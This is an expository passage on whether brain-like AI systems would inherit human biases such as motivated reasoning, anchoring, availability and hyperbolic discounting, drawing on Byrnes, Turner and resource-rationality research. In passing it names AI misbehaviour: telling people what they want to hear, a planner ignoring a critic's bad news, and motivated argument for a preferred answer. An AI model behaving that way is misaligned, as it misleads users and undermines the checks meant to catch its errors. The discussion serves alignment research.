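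A critic of the essay pointed out that brain regions nevertheless do much the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a very specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. The essay's author replied, correctly, that damage would have this effect on learned skills too. But the ferret experiments show only that cortex can learn an unfamiliar sensory job. That makes it more plausible that people learn their biases, though it doesn't show whether the sunk cost fallacy is learned.

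### Finding a concept without knowing its address

Turner's critics suggested several other ways programmers might access a concept even if nobody can predict where it will end up.

One of them used the example of imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a crude innate circuit that responds to large moving things that stay nearby. Normally that means a parent, so the circuit directs the chick's learning towards the parent, which the chick soon learns to recognise in a much more sophisticated way. Because the circuit is crude, the chick may instead follow a human or a glider if that is the first large moving thing it encounters. The critic believes that human empathy and jealousy develop similarly from simple cues such as tone of voice and where people are looking.

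Turner answered that imprinting always starts from something an animal can sense directly, so it doesn't show that genes can access an abstract concept. This seems right for biases, because a sunk cost has no typical look or sound, unlike a parent, which is large and moves about.

Another critic thought Turner had overlooked the body. Long before animals had a cortex, evolution had given them systems for regulating hunger, fear and other bodily states. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from those older systems, which ties learned concepts to those signals. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon produces some of the chemical changes that come with fear. Genes could therefore influence what people do about danger without any circuit having to find the concept in the cortex. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence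 that the mechanism extends to abstract ideas.

These objections weaken Turner's claims about human values more than the argument about biases. Danger and family have bodily or sensory signs that evolution could use, while anchoring doesn't seem to have any.

Motivated reasoning may be an exception, because programmers could detect it from the valence signal. In Byrnes's design, that signal comes from a part of the system that programmers lay out themselves, so they know where to find it. They could write a rule that forces the AI to stay with a thought for a while, whatever its subject, whenever the AI is about to drop it for being very unpleasant.

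Human anxiety may do something similar. Byrnes now compares it to the reflex that makes people turn towards a sudden loud noise, repeated perhaps several times a second when the feeling is intense. It is an imprecise way to find the flaws in a plan. One of Byrnes's readers argued that it works only for people who dread being wrong more than almost anything else, and that such dread is painful and tends to reinforce itself. Byrnes replied that he gets some benefit from a very slight worry about publishing something embarrassing. An AI with a rule like this would waste time on thoughts it should drop, such as the idea of driving off a bridge, and programmers would have to decide how much of that to tolerate.

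The most serious objection to the argument is that a few examples can identify a concept wherever it is. Genes could in principle encode a few pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. The critic who proposed this didn't think the brain really does it for trees.

Programmers could remove such biases much more easily than genes could. They could train an AI, show it a thousand descriptions of people throwing good money after bad, record which patterns of activity appeared, and write a rule that referred to those patterns. The critic thought such methods probably work on many existing networks, but worried that they would fail on a very powerful AI whose concepts were unlike ours.

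Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) discusses the related problem of how to make an AI's rewards depend on its learned concepts of people and their feelings. He leans towards using interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent, rather than imitating the brain's solution.

So premise 3 is true only before training. Programmers couldn't write a complete rule in advance, but they could write one after training, or write code in advance that searches for the concept once it exists. Neither fix would be permanent, because a brain-like AI would keep learning and its concepts would presumably shift. Somebody would have to keep checking that the rule still referred to the right thing.

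### One mode for planning and another for finding faults

A reader of Byrnes's essay on valence and beliefs proposed adjusting how an AI evaluates thoughts. He doubted that motivated reasoning was as fundamental as Byrnes had suggested, because an AI's way of evaluating thoughts might have "adjustable knobs" that made it easier to change than a human's.

Byrnes interpreted the proposal to mean that an AI could perhaps have one mode for deciding what to build and another for looking for problems. On this reading, the thought "the widget will fail" should count against a plan when a designer is deciding what to build, but encourage her to continue when she is looking for problems. The human brain uses the same evaluator for both jobs, which is why looking for problems is so unpleasant.

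In the earlier widget example, the designer dropped the question because failure scored −3 and curiosity only +1. In a fault-finding mode, failure would score +3, bringing the total to +4, and she would gladly keep looking for ways the widget could break.

Byrnes's "current low-confidence guess" was that this wouldn't work, because he doubted that the two modes could be kept apart. An engineer sketching a bridge may notice a weak joint, move it, see that the new position causes a different problem and change the material, all within a few seconds. She is planning and finding faults at once, and Byrnes suspected that this mixture is important for good work.

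Byrnes also pointed out that any intelligent system has to decide how to divide its time between making plans and criticising them, which requires comparing the value of both activities on a single scale. The best division depends on the situation, so the system should learn it, and he thought it would be hard for programmers to write anything flexible enough. If someone did get the idea to work, he expected the result to be almost equivalent to an AI that had learned good habits of self-criticism.

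Premise 4 creates a further difficulty. The fault-finding mode has to reverse the valence of the widget's failure and leave other thoughts alone. If it reversed the valence of everything, the designer would also be attracted to the thought of going home and forgetting about the widget, if she had been trying to resist that thought. But to reverse only the valence of the widget's failure, the code has to find that concept, which is the original problem.

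Programmers could try to get around this by building a separate planner and critic, and rewarding the critic whenever a failure it predicted turned up in testing. Ordinary code can detect a failed test without inspecting either system's world model. The critic would act as a software red team, and Byrnes's doubts about separating two modes of a single mind don't directly apply to this design. But something would still have to decide how long to run the critic and whether to believe it. If the planner made those decisions, it could ignore bad news, as a manager can ignore a red team. The critic would also be of little use for plans that nobody can test.

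### What programmers do control

One of Turner's readers complained that "directly specified" is ill-defined, and suggested asking instead how easily a trait changes when the genes change, compared with when the environment changes. The same approach works for an AI. Although no line of code contains the sunk cost fallacy, some lines probably affect how strong it is.

The reward function is the most important part of the source code. In his notes, Byrnes suggests leaving out the human drives that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them. He would keep some version of what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel good when their friends are happy, and Approval Reward, which makes them feel good when people they admire think well of them.

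Approval Reward shows why it is hard to remove a bias by changing the reward function. An AI without this drive would have no fear of embarrassment to distort its reasoning. But Byrnes thinks the same drive also produces pride, including the pride some people take in being honest or in testing their plans. Removing the drive might therefore make the AI's reasoning worse.

Byrnes's tentative solution depends on where pride comes from. A child may take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children at school admire this knowledge, or because she loves the films so much that they have become part of how she sees herself. Byrnes would like an AI to care about the truth in the second way, which would make it less tempted to tell people what they wanted to hear. He has only a vague idea of how to do this.

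A reader of Byrnes's earlier essay suggested the simpler approach of rewarding an AI for doing well in forecasting tournaments. Byrnes thought this was a perfectly good idea, provided it was only part of the AI's motivation. The tournaments would give the AI regular, unambiguous feedback on questions where people seldom get any. It is less clear whether the resulting carefulness would carry over to questions that never get a clear answer.

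Programmers also control how the AI discounts later rewards, the size and reliability of its memory, and how much computation it can use for each decision, all of which could affect its biases. An AI could keep an exact record of its failed predictions, whereas people tend to forget bad news. More computation would have helped the students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers. But even with a perfect memory and plenty of computing power, an AI still has to decide which records to consult and what to compute, and it may not check whether its plan has failed if it would rather not know.

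### The older hope for a mind without human biases

Early writers on AI safety were more optimistic that a designed mind could avoid human biases. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early work on how to build a benevolent AI, explains self-serving beliefs in much the same way as the persuasion theory discussed earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines four equally competent people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and says truthfully that she would do about as well as anyone else. The third wants the perks but lies that she would do better than the others, and her neighbours are good at spotting lies. The fourth wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would be by far the best chief. He wins because he can make the grandest promises without lying. On this account, an AI need not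 have the same bias, because no such contest would have shaped it.

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could do without pleasure and pain. If it tripped on a banana peel while crossing a room, it could work out that a distraction was the cause, then give more weight to the mental processes that had suggested looking at the floor and less to the ones that had distracted it. In his view, humans have a cruder system only because it evolved long before there was any general intelligence to do the job deliberately.

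Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about biases in general, that an AGI "might never have the biases in the first place". Sotala distinguishes errors from limited computing power or outdated assumptions, errors from treating every mind as human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful. He gives an example of a mental shortcut: someone trying to predict how much a company will grow in five years unconsciously answers an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind might be able to edit that shortcut.

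If a bias comes from a specifically human social drive, programmers can leave that drive out, and Byrnes agrees that they should leave out several such drives. More computing power should also reduce some errors. Sotala cites research by Stanovich and West (1998), who found that more intelligent people were less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one knew it would happen.

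The idea that a mind could edit its own shortcuts has held up less well. Yudkowsky described an AI that could identify the processes that caused its errors, and Sotala described one that could rewrite its forecasting procedure. Sotala noted that such advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and modern neural networks are so far neither. Both writers also traced self-serving beliefs to social life, whereas Byrnes's mechanism would operate even in an AI without social drives.

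The LessWrong essay on universal learning suggests that the older view seemed natural because much of the site's writing about biases drew on Cosmides and Tooby, who see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems. Engineers can avoid a bias that belongs to one of those programs by not building the program. But if a general learner picks up the bias, they have to pay attention to what the learner experiences, which is why the essay recommends controlling an AI through its training.

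### What can't be fixed in code may be fixable elsewhere

The argument that programmers could not remove such biases in the source code concerns only what they can do before training. It has no bearing on what the system can learn afterwards. For example, nobody can write French into an AI's learning rules, but many AIs learn to speak it. Similarly, people have never been able to remove a bias by editing their genes, but they invented the scientific method, which helps them correct for biases.

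Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He has said, partly as a joke, that anyone who wants an AGI to have accurate beliefs should send it to rationality classes and have it read *The Scout Mindset*, a popular book about thinking honestly. He suggests that if the AGI didn't see the point on its own, programmers might adjust its trained evaluator so that the AGI felt excited about reading the book, as people do when someone they greatly admire recommends one.

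## Would any mind with limited computing time show anchoring and availability?

Turner objected that limited computing power could explain almost any mistake. Resource rationality, the view that many biases result from making the best use of limited time and computation, is an attempt to be more specific. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They work out how a mind should think when thinking takes time, then check whether people make the errors that this way of thinking would produce.

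The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out that a chess player can't find the best move by considering every possible continuation of the game, because there are about 10^120 of them. He thought people settle for options that are good enough. In the 1990s the AI researcher Stuart Russell and his colleagues proposed a more exact standard called bounded optimality. A machine is boundedly optimal if it runs the program that makes the best use of its hardware and time, even if that program sometimes gives wrong answers.

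A shopper who spends an hour finding the cheapest tin of tomatoes has wasted the hour. Similarly, a mind with limited computing time should usually stop before its estimate is perfect. The remaining errors are still a bias if they all go in the same direction, but they aren't a sign that the mind is badly designed.

### Why stopping early leaves an estimate near its anchor

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman's *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* derives anchoring from a method that statisticians often use on computers. The method starts with a guess and considers a small random change. It adopts the new guess if it is more plausible, and adopts it half the time if it is only half as plausible. After enough steps, the guesses are right on average wherever the process began, but the early ones remain close to the starting point. Statisticians normally throw those early guesses away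 and run the method for thousands of steps, which someone who has to answer within a few seconds can't do.

On average, each step closes a roughly constant share of the remaining gap. If r is the share left after one step, then after n steps:

error = (anchor − truth) × rⁿ

("Truth" here means the answer that the person's knowledge supports, which could itself be wrong.)

Suppose the true percentage of African countries in the United Nations is 30 and r is 0.8, so each step closes a fifth of the gap. After five steps, about 33% of the gap is left. Someone who starts from 65 is 35 points too high at first and 11.5 points too high after five steps, so their estimate is 41.5. Someone who starts from 10 reaches 23.4. The two have the same knowledge and reason the same way, but their answers are 18 points apart. This is close to the real result of the wheel of fortune experiment, but only because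 the made-up values of r and n happen to suit it.

They could get closer to 30 by thinking for longer, but it might not be worth it. Suppose each point of error and each step of thought adds a penalty of 1. For the person who starts from 65, the penalties are as follows.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 0 | 35.0 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 9 | 4.7 | 9 | 13.7 |
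| 15 | 1.2 | 15 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 20.4 |

This person should stop after nine steps, at 34.7, knowing that more thought would probably improve the answer. The ninth step removes 1.2 points of error, but a tenth would remove only 0.9, too little to justify the extra time. The person who starts from 10 should stop after seven steps, at 25.8.

The best amount of error to leave is approximately c / ln(1/r), where c is the penalty for each step of thinking. In this example, it is 4.5. This amount doubles if the penalty doubles, and it reaches zero only if there is no penalty.

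In practice, a mind can't know how far the anchor is from the answer without already knowing the answer. A more realistic mind would choose a number of steps that works well on average for questions of that kind. The same fraction of every gap would then remain, so anchors further from the truth would cause larger errors. In simulations by Lieder and colleagues, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer across a wide range of trade-offs between time and accuracy.

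*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a similar model in which the effect of taking too few steps depends on where the process starts. The model shows anchoring if an experimenter supplies the starting point, because its beliefs stay too close to that point. If it starts from its own previous prediction, it tends to repeat that prediction instead.

### Why rare disasters come to mind so easily

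With availability, the difficulty is choosing which possibilities to think about. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu assume that people judge an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes.

A walker is deciding whether to take a shortcut across a frozen lake. She has a 99% chance of saving a little time, which is worth 1 to her, and a 1% chance of falling through the ice, which is worth −200. On average the shortcut is worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so she should walk around the lake. But she only has time to imagine three crossings. If she imagined falling as often as it happens, there would be a 97% chance that none of the three included a fall and she took the shortcut.

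She would do better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by its extremeness, which is how far its value is from what she expects (here, zero). That gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for a safe crossing and 0.01 × 200 = 2 for a fall, so about two thirds of the crossings she imagines end in the water. To correct for exaggerating the danger, she divides the value of each imagined outcome by its extremeness. Every safe crossing then counts as +1 and every fall as −1, so she only has to see which she imagined more often. With three imagined crossings, she makes the right choice 74% of the time, compared with 3% for unbiased imagining.

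The drawback is a distorted idea of how common falls are. She can apply the same correction by counting each fall as only 1/200 of a safe crossing. If she imagines two falls and one safe crossing, her estimate is about 1%, which is right. But 30% of the time she imagines only falls and, with no safe crossings to compare them with, concludes that a fall is certain. Over many decisions, her average estimate of the risk is about 30%. If she had time to imagine ten crossings, it would be about 3%.

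The advantage of this method is much greater for rarer disasters. If a choice has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a person who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability must imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the catastrophe.

A mind could get the right mixture without doing this arithmetic. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the strength of a memory depends on how far an outcome's value differed from what the person expected. After thousands of uneventful drives home and one crash, the crash comes to mind far more often than its frequency justifies, because it left a stronger memory.

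They tested this by asking 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy, and to rate how extreme each event was. The 78 participants who passed the attention checks tended to overestimate an event's frequency more when the event was more extreme (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%, and underestimated moving house by 52%. However, they didn't significantly overestimate serious injury or illness, which they also considered very extreme.

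The survey results have other possible explanations. Earlier research found that people overestimate causes of death that get heavy media coverage, so the participants' errors may come from a biased sample of the world rather than biased recall. Careless answers could also produce part of the effect. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* points out that when a scale has a lower limit, random errors raise the average estimate of a rare event, because there is little room for error below the true answer.

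Laboratory gambles provide better evidence because the experimenter controls what people have seen. In experiments by Madan and colleagues (2014), a risky option gave an extreme result and a moderate one equally often. Most people thought of the extreme result first, and those whose memories were more biased also made more biased choices.

But people sometimes give rare events too little weight. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that when people learn about a gamble by playing it repeatedly, they consistently choose as if events with less than a 20% chance were even less likely than they are. Lieder and colleagues can partly explain this, because people can't recall a disaster they have never experienced or have forgotten.

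Their formula also does little to explain why people underestimate how many words have r as the third letter, since few people find some of these words more exciting than others. That error comes from how people search their memory.

### What happens when time or mistakes cost more

The derivation of anchoring predicts that people should move further from their starting point when mistakes are penalized more heavily, and less far when time is penalized more heavily. Testing this doesn't require knowing the exact penalty for thinking. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) tested it with a game about catching buses. Participants saw ten examples of when a bus had left and then predicted when a passenger would get on. They started each prediction with 100 points. Depending on the round, they lost points for time (30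 per second), for inaccuracy, for both or for neither.

In the first experiment, the 24 participants remaining after exclusions chose their own starting points. In the second, 43 participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time, which served as an anchor. The researchers then estimated how much of the distance from the starting point to the right answer people had covered.

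| Starting point | Cost of time | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own | None | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| People's own | High | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Given | None | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Given | High | 24.5% | 32.0% |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, but the percentages probably exaggerate the anchoring. Bus delays are hard to predict, so even the best possible predictions would be closer to the average delay than the actual delays were. In the analysis, this would count as a failure to adjust.

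The anchors also had surprisingly little effect. In Lieder and colleagues' example, the buses are 20 minutes apart, which would put the low and high anchors 20 minutes apart too. If people had started from those times and covered only about 30% of the distance to the answer, their predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes, but on average they differed by 2. It seems more likely that people started from a typical delay and that the anchor shifted their predictions slightly. The experiments show that people take more care when it is rewarded, but they are weaker evidence for the particular process that the theory describes.

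Older experiments had suggested that people adjust only from anchors they think of themselves. For example, many people asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest start at 100°C and work down. Epley and Gilovich (2006) found that on questions like this, people covered about 101% of the distance from the anchor to the right answer, but only 72% while remembering a string of eight letters. Rewards for accuracy improved answers to these questions but not to questions where the experimenter supplied the anchor, so Epley and Gilovich concluded that supplied anchors work in some other way.

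Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found a simpler explanation, based on whether people know which way to adjust. People estimating the boiling point of water on Everest know to adjust down from the usual temperature. When an experimenter supplies a number, they often don't know whether the answer is higher or lower, so extra effort may move their estimate in the wrong direction. When the researchers told people the right direction, rewards for accuracy also reduced anchoring on supplied numbers. This may be why paying people didn't reduce anchoring in the wheel of fortune experiment.

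Recent results are much less favourable. Röseler and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people and couldn't confirm that having less time brings estimates closer to the anchor. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers so that people could respond faster. They also cite a replication of Epley and Gilovich's work, led by Röseler, in which neither mental load nor a warning changed the strength of anchoring. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess after waking during the night didn't magnify the bias either.

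These studies don't rule out every form of adjustment, and Röseler and colleagues still consider adjustment models the most promising approach, though they recommend discarding the current version. The mathematical case that limited thinking time can cause anchoring is currently much stronger than the evidence that it is the main cause in people.

### Other explanations of anchoring

The best-known rival explanation is selective recall. If someone asks whether a blue whale weighs more than 300 tonnes, you think of reasons why it might be that heavy. Those reasons are still fresh when you give your own estimate, so the estimate is too high. Both explanations could be true, because nobody can recall everything relevant to a question, and reusing facts that have just come to mind takes less computation than searching for new ones. But selective recall has had replication problems too, as Harris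 and colleagues (2019) repeatedly failed to reproduce one of its key results.

*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* proposes that people give the wrong weight to different kinds of information. On this account, anchoring comes from relying too much on what one already believes, and availability from relying too much on vivid evidence. Thinking longer wouldn't necessarily help, because a person could keep applying the wrong weights.

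Anchoring can also come from how a memory system combines its contents. ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, makes decisions by blending its records of similar past problems. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* reports that this blending pulls answers towards the average, which often produces anchoring. The program doesn't want any particular answer to be true, so its anchoring supports the idea that motivation isn't necessary for this bias. It also shows that stopping early isn't the only possible cause.

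### Random anchors and convenient costs

Resource rationality may explain why people stop adjusting their estimates too soon, but it doesn't explain why they start from a number they know came from a wheel of fortune. Its supporters have suggested that the random number may be the only one people have in mind, and that thinking of a better one takes effort. They also argue that people reasonably assume an experimenter wouldn't ask whether the answer is above or below a number if that were obvious, so even a random number seems like a hint.

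The suggestion about effort is plausible for someone who knows almost nothing about the subject. The suggestion about hints is less convincing when people have watched the wheel spin. But the failed dice experiments suggest that anchoring on plainly random numbers may be weak or absent, which would leave less to explain.

A more basic worry is that a theorist can make almost any error look optimal by choosing the right penalty for each step of thinking. In the example above, the ideal estimate is 34.7 if the penalty is 1 and 41.5 if it is 2.5. Unless someone measures the penalty independently, neither estimate could count against the theory.

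Estimates of the penalty people face for each step of thinking don't inspire much confidence. When Lieder and colleagues fitted their early model to the experiment with the eight letters, the penalty per step was 0.31 units of error for people who had to remember the letters and 0.18 for those who didn't, a ratio of less than two. A later version of the model, fitted to the same kind of data, put the penalties at 4.58% and 0.003% of the penalty for error, a ratio of about 1,500. Both versions can reproduce the finding that busy people adjust less, but their estimates can't both be accurate measures of the penalty for thinking.

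In their work on extreme events, Lieder and colleagues concede that, without separate measurements of people's mental resources, they can conclude only that these biases could be rational in principle. They suggest measuring how long it takes a person to imagine a single outcome, which would limit what a theorist could assume about the time and effort that thinking takes.

Resource rationality also has trouble explaining errors that get worse when people have better information. Critics give the example of belief polarisation, in which evidence against a cherished belief makes people hold it more strongly. A shortage of time could explain why people change their minds too little, but it is harder to see why it would move them in the wrong direction. Motivated reasoning seems to explain that better.

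### What limited computation predicts for an AI

A mind with limited computing time will anchor if it starts from a number someone has mentioned, improves the estimate gradually and stops early. Not every such mind has to work this way. An AI could avoid anchoring by starting somewhere else, or by making one estimate from a low starting point and another from a high one and noticing that they disagree. But an AI that did start from the mentioned number and stop early would have the bias whatever its reward function was, so programmers couldn't prevent it by leaving out human drives.

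If limited computing time causes anchoring, the bias should shrink quickly as computing time becomes more plentiful. Suppose the mind in the earlier example takes another step only if it reduces the error by at least 1. It should then take nine steps and accept an error of 4.7. If more computing time lowers that threshold to 0.1, it should take 20 steps and accept an error of 0.4. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore removes more than 90% of the error with roughly twice as many steps.

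Whether an AI shows anchoring and availability depends on how much computation it uses for each decision, not on how powerful it is overall. An AI that makes millions of small judgements a day may use very little on each. A well-designed one might deliberately accept some anchoring on questions that hardly matter, but it should anchor less when the stakes are high.

Availability bias should also shrink as an AI considers more possibilities, and it depends heavily on how the AI's memory works. A program that can search a complete dictionary by third letter should not misjudge how many words have a given letter in that position, but an AI that can recall only a few examples could make the same mistake as a person.

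Motivation matters slightly more for availability than for anchoring. The walker on the frozen lake exaggerates the risk of falling because a fall would be so bad for her, not because she wants to believe that the ice is dangerous. A mind that valued nothing would have no reason to exaggerate the risk. Lieder and colleagues show how a network could learn this bias by strengthening its memory of an outcome in proportion to how surprisingly good or bad it was. The brain's dopamine system appears to signal this kind of surprise, and a brain-like AI with a reward function and a learned evaluator could easily have an equivalent.

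An experimenter could try to tell these biases apart from motivated reasoning by giving an AI more time, as researchers can with today's language models. An AI that wanted a particular answer might use the time to find better arguments for it.

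## Where does hyperbolic discounting come from, and would an AI have it?

Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a reward draws near. Whether a mind does this depends on the shape of its discount curve. Economists and AI researchers usually assume an exponential curve, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value for each day of delay. If A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days and g is a number slightly below 1, the present value of the reward is:

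V = A × g^D

The hyperbolic curve, which usually fits people's choices better, is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means more impatience. Suppose someone with a k of 0.05 a day can have 100 now or 120 in ten days. The 120 is worth only 120 / 1.5 = 80 to her, so she takes the 100. If both rewards are 60 days further off, the 100 is worth 25 and the 120 is worth 26.7, so she plans to wait for the larger one. She will switch to the smaller reward when it is less than 30 days away.

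| Days until the 100 | 100, hyperbolic | 120, hyperbolic | 100, exponential | 120, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| 30 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

The exponential columns use a g of 0.98, and the 100 is ahead at every date. Under exponential discounting, the value of the larger reward divided by the value of the smaller one is always 1.2 × g^10, because the days until the smaller reward cancel out. The ratio is 0.98 when g is 0.98, so this person never wants to wait, but if g were 0.99 it would be 1.09 and she always would. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) notes that the economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that no other curve has this property if people apply the same curve afresh each day.

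An AI that discounted exponentially could still be extremely short-sighted, but it would stick to its plans. To know whether an AI would share people's inconsistency, we need to know why people don't discount exponentially.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

One reason to discount a future reward is that it may never arrive. If the risk of losing it is constant and known, the right discount curve is exponential. With a risk rate of λ per day, the chance that the reward still exists after D days is e^(−λD), or g^D with g = e^(−λ).

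In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how to discount a delayed reward when the risk of losing it is constant but unknown. A lender faces this problem with a stranger who may be reliable, with a 1% chance of disappearing each day, or unreliable, with a 10% chance. If both are equally likely, the average risk on the first day is 5.5%. But an unreliable borrower would probably disappear within a month, so one who is still around after 30 days is about 95% likely to be reliable, and the daily risk is then only about 1.5%. The lender should therefore discount steeply over the first few days and much less steeply after that.

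Sozou's calculation allows every possible risk rate. It treats low rates as more likely than high ones, using an exponential distribution with an average of k. The chance that the reward survives for D days is then the average of all the exponential curves, weighted by how likely each rate is:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1 / (1 + kD)

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, and there is some evidence that people think about delays this way. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fall hyperbolically as the delay gets longer.

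An unknown risk explains the shape of the curve but not the change of mind. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that someone who has waited a long time without losing the reward has learned that the risk is probably low, so she should be more patient than before. In the example above, after 60 days of waiting, her k should have fallen from 0.05 to 0.0125. The 120 in ten days would then be worth 106.7, and she would wait for it as planned. An unknown risk therefore leads to reversals only in a mind that keeps using its original curve despite new evidence. Evolution may have given animals such a fixed curve, and a programmer could give one to an AI, but an AI that updated its estimate of the risk wouldn't reverse its choices for this reason.

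Dasgupta and Maskin prefer to explain hyperbolic discounting by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Say the raspberries are worth 10 and due to ripen in five days, and the blackberries are worth 12 and due in ten. Each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on each day before it is due, and crows may eat the fruit, at a rate of 5% a day. With these made-up numbers, the raspberries are worth 8.1 at the start and the blackberries 8.4, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by the fifth day, the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening early. They are now worth 9.8 and the raspberries 10, so the bird should switch.

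The bird in this example behaves sensibly. Dasgupta and Maskin think the urge to switch leads to mistakes only in unusual situations, such as when people spend their Christmas savings on a summer holiday even though the date of Christmas is certain. An AI could make the same mistake if it formed its habits in an environment where rewards often came early and was then used in one where rewards came on fixed dates.

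### Several learners with different time scales

A mind could also discount hyperbolically without estimating any risks, if it contained several learners that each discounted exponentially at a different rate. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent made up of many such learners, each with its own estimates of what actions were worth, and found that the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically.

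Two learners are enough to produce a preference reversal. Suppose an agent averages the valuations of two learners, one with a daily discount factor (g) of 0.8 and the other with a g of 0.99, to choose between 100 now and 120 in ten days. The first learner values the 120 at 13 and the second values it at 109. The average is 61, so the agent takes the 100. When both rewards are 60 days further away, the first learner values both at almost nothing, so the second learner's valuations determine the choice and the agent prefers the 120.

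The mathematics is the same as in Sozou's derivation, except that the different discount rates belong to parts of the mind instead of possible states of the world. The mix of learners doesn't change when a reward survives another day. Sozou's lender learns that the borrower is reliable and stops worrying, but the short-sighted part of this agent is still there when the reward is near. Mixed time scales therefore explain preference reversals better than an unknown risk does.

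Recent recordings suggest that the brain contains such a mixture. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice performing two tasks. These neurons signal how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. Different neurons discounted future rewards at different rates, and a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in the other, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a similar spread in rats, with different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions.

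A mixture of discount rates is useful because a learner with only one can't tell a small reward coming soon from a large one far away, since both may have the same present value. Comparing valuations at several rates reveals both the reward's size and its timing. In a simulated maze, Masset and colleagues found that an agent with one discount rate made the best choice at most 83% of the time, while an agent with two did so 94% of the time.

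However, a mind with several time scales doesn't have to discount hyperbolically. In those simulations, a further network received the different valuations and could learn to combine them however the task required. The recordings show that the brain has valuations on several time scales, which could produce a hyperbolic curve if averaged, but not that this averaging causes people's preference reversals.

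### Foggy forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that is perfectly patient but still appears to discount. It judges future events by imagining them, and its guesses become less accurate the further ahead it looks. A sensible agent allows for this inaccuracy by moving its estimate towards what is normal for events of that kind, just as someone who hears a wild rumour about a new restaurant will probably expect something closer to an average meal.

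The best weight to give a guess is the variance of the true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. If the variance of the errors grows in proportion to the delay, the weight is:

1 / (1 + αD)

Here α is the amount by which the variance of the errors grows each day, divided by the variance of the true values. Suppose α is 0.05 and events are worth zero on average. An event ten days away with a true value of 120 will then get an average estimate of 80, the same as for the impatient person at the beginning of this section. This agent doesn't mind waiting, but its estimates are less accurate for events further away.

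Someone who knew that both rewards were unusually good could predict that the agent would tend to switch to the smaller one as the rewards got closer. The agent couldn't predict this, because it is already making the best use of what it knows. So it is hard to call its behaviour irrational, even though it looks like hyperbolic discounting from the outside.

If apparent impatience comes from poor forecasts, as this theory holds, an AI's impatience should shrink as its world model improves, and the AI should be most patient about subjects it understands well. Setting g to 1 in the source code wouldn't remove the impatience, because it doesn't come from g. The theory applies less naturally to a choice between two stated sums of money, which leaves little to imagine except perhaps what the money would buy.

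### Difficult arithmetic

Hyperbolic discounting may also arise because people try to discount exponentially but miscalculate. Working out what a payment in three years is worth today requires repeated multiplication, which most people find difficult, and people who are unsure of an answer tend to treat different delays as more alike than they are. They then discount too much over short delays and too little over long ones, which matches the shape of a hyperbolic curve.

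Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with tasks that required the same kind of calculation but paid participants immediately. Each payment was an amount that shrank by a fixed proportion over a number of steps. For example, if $100 shrinks by 4% at each step, it is worth $96 after one step and about $9 after 60. Someone who guesses $90 and $25 has gone too low on the first and too high on the second, which is the hyperbolic pattern, but impatience can't explain these errors because there is no delay. People's valuations in these tasks were nearly identical to their valuations of delayed payments. The pattern was stronger in people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently, and when the experimenters made the problem more complicated.

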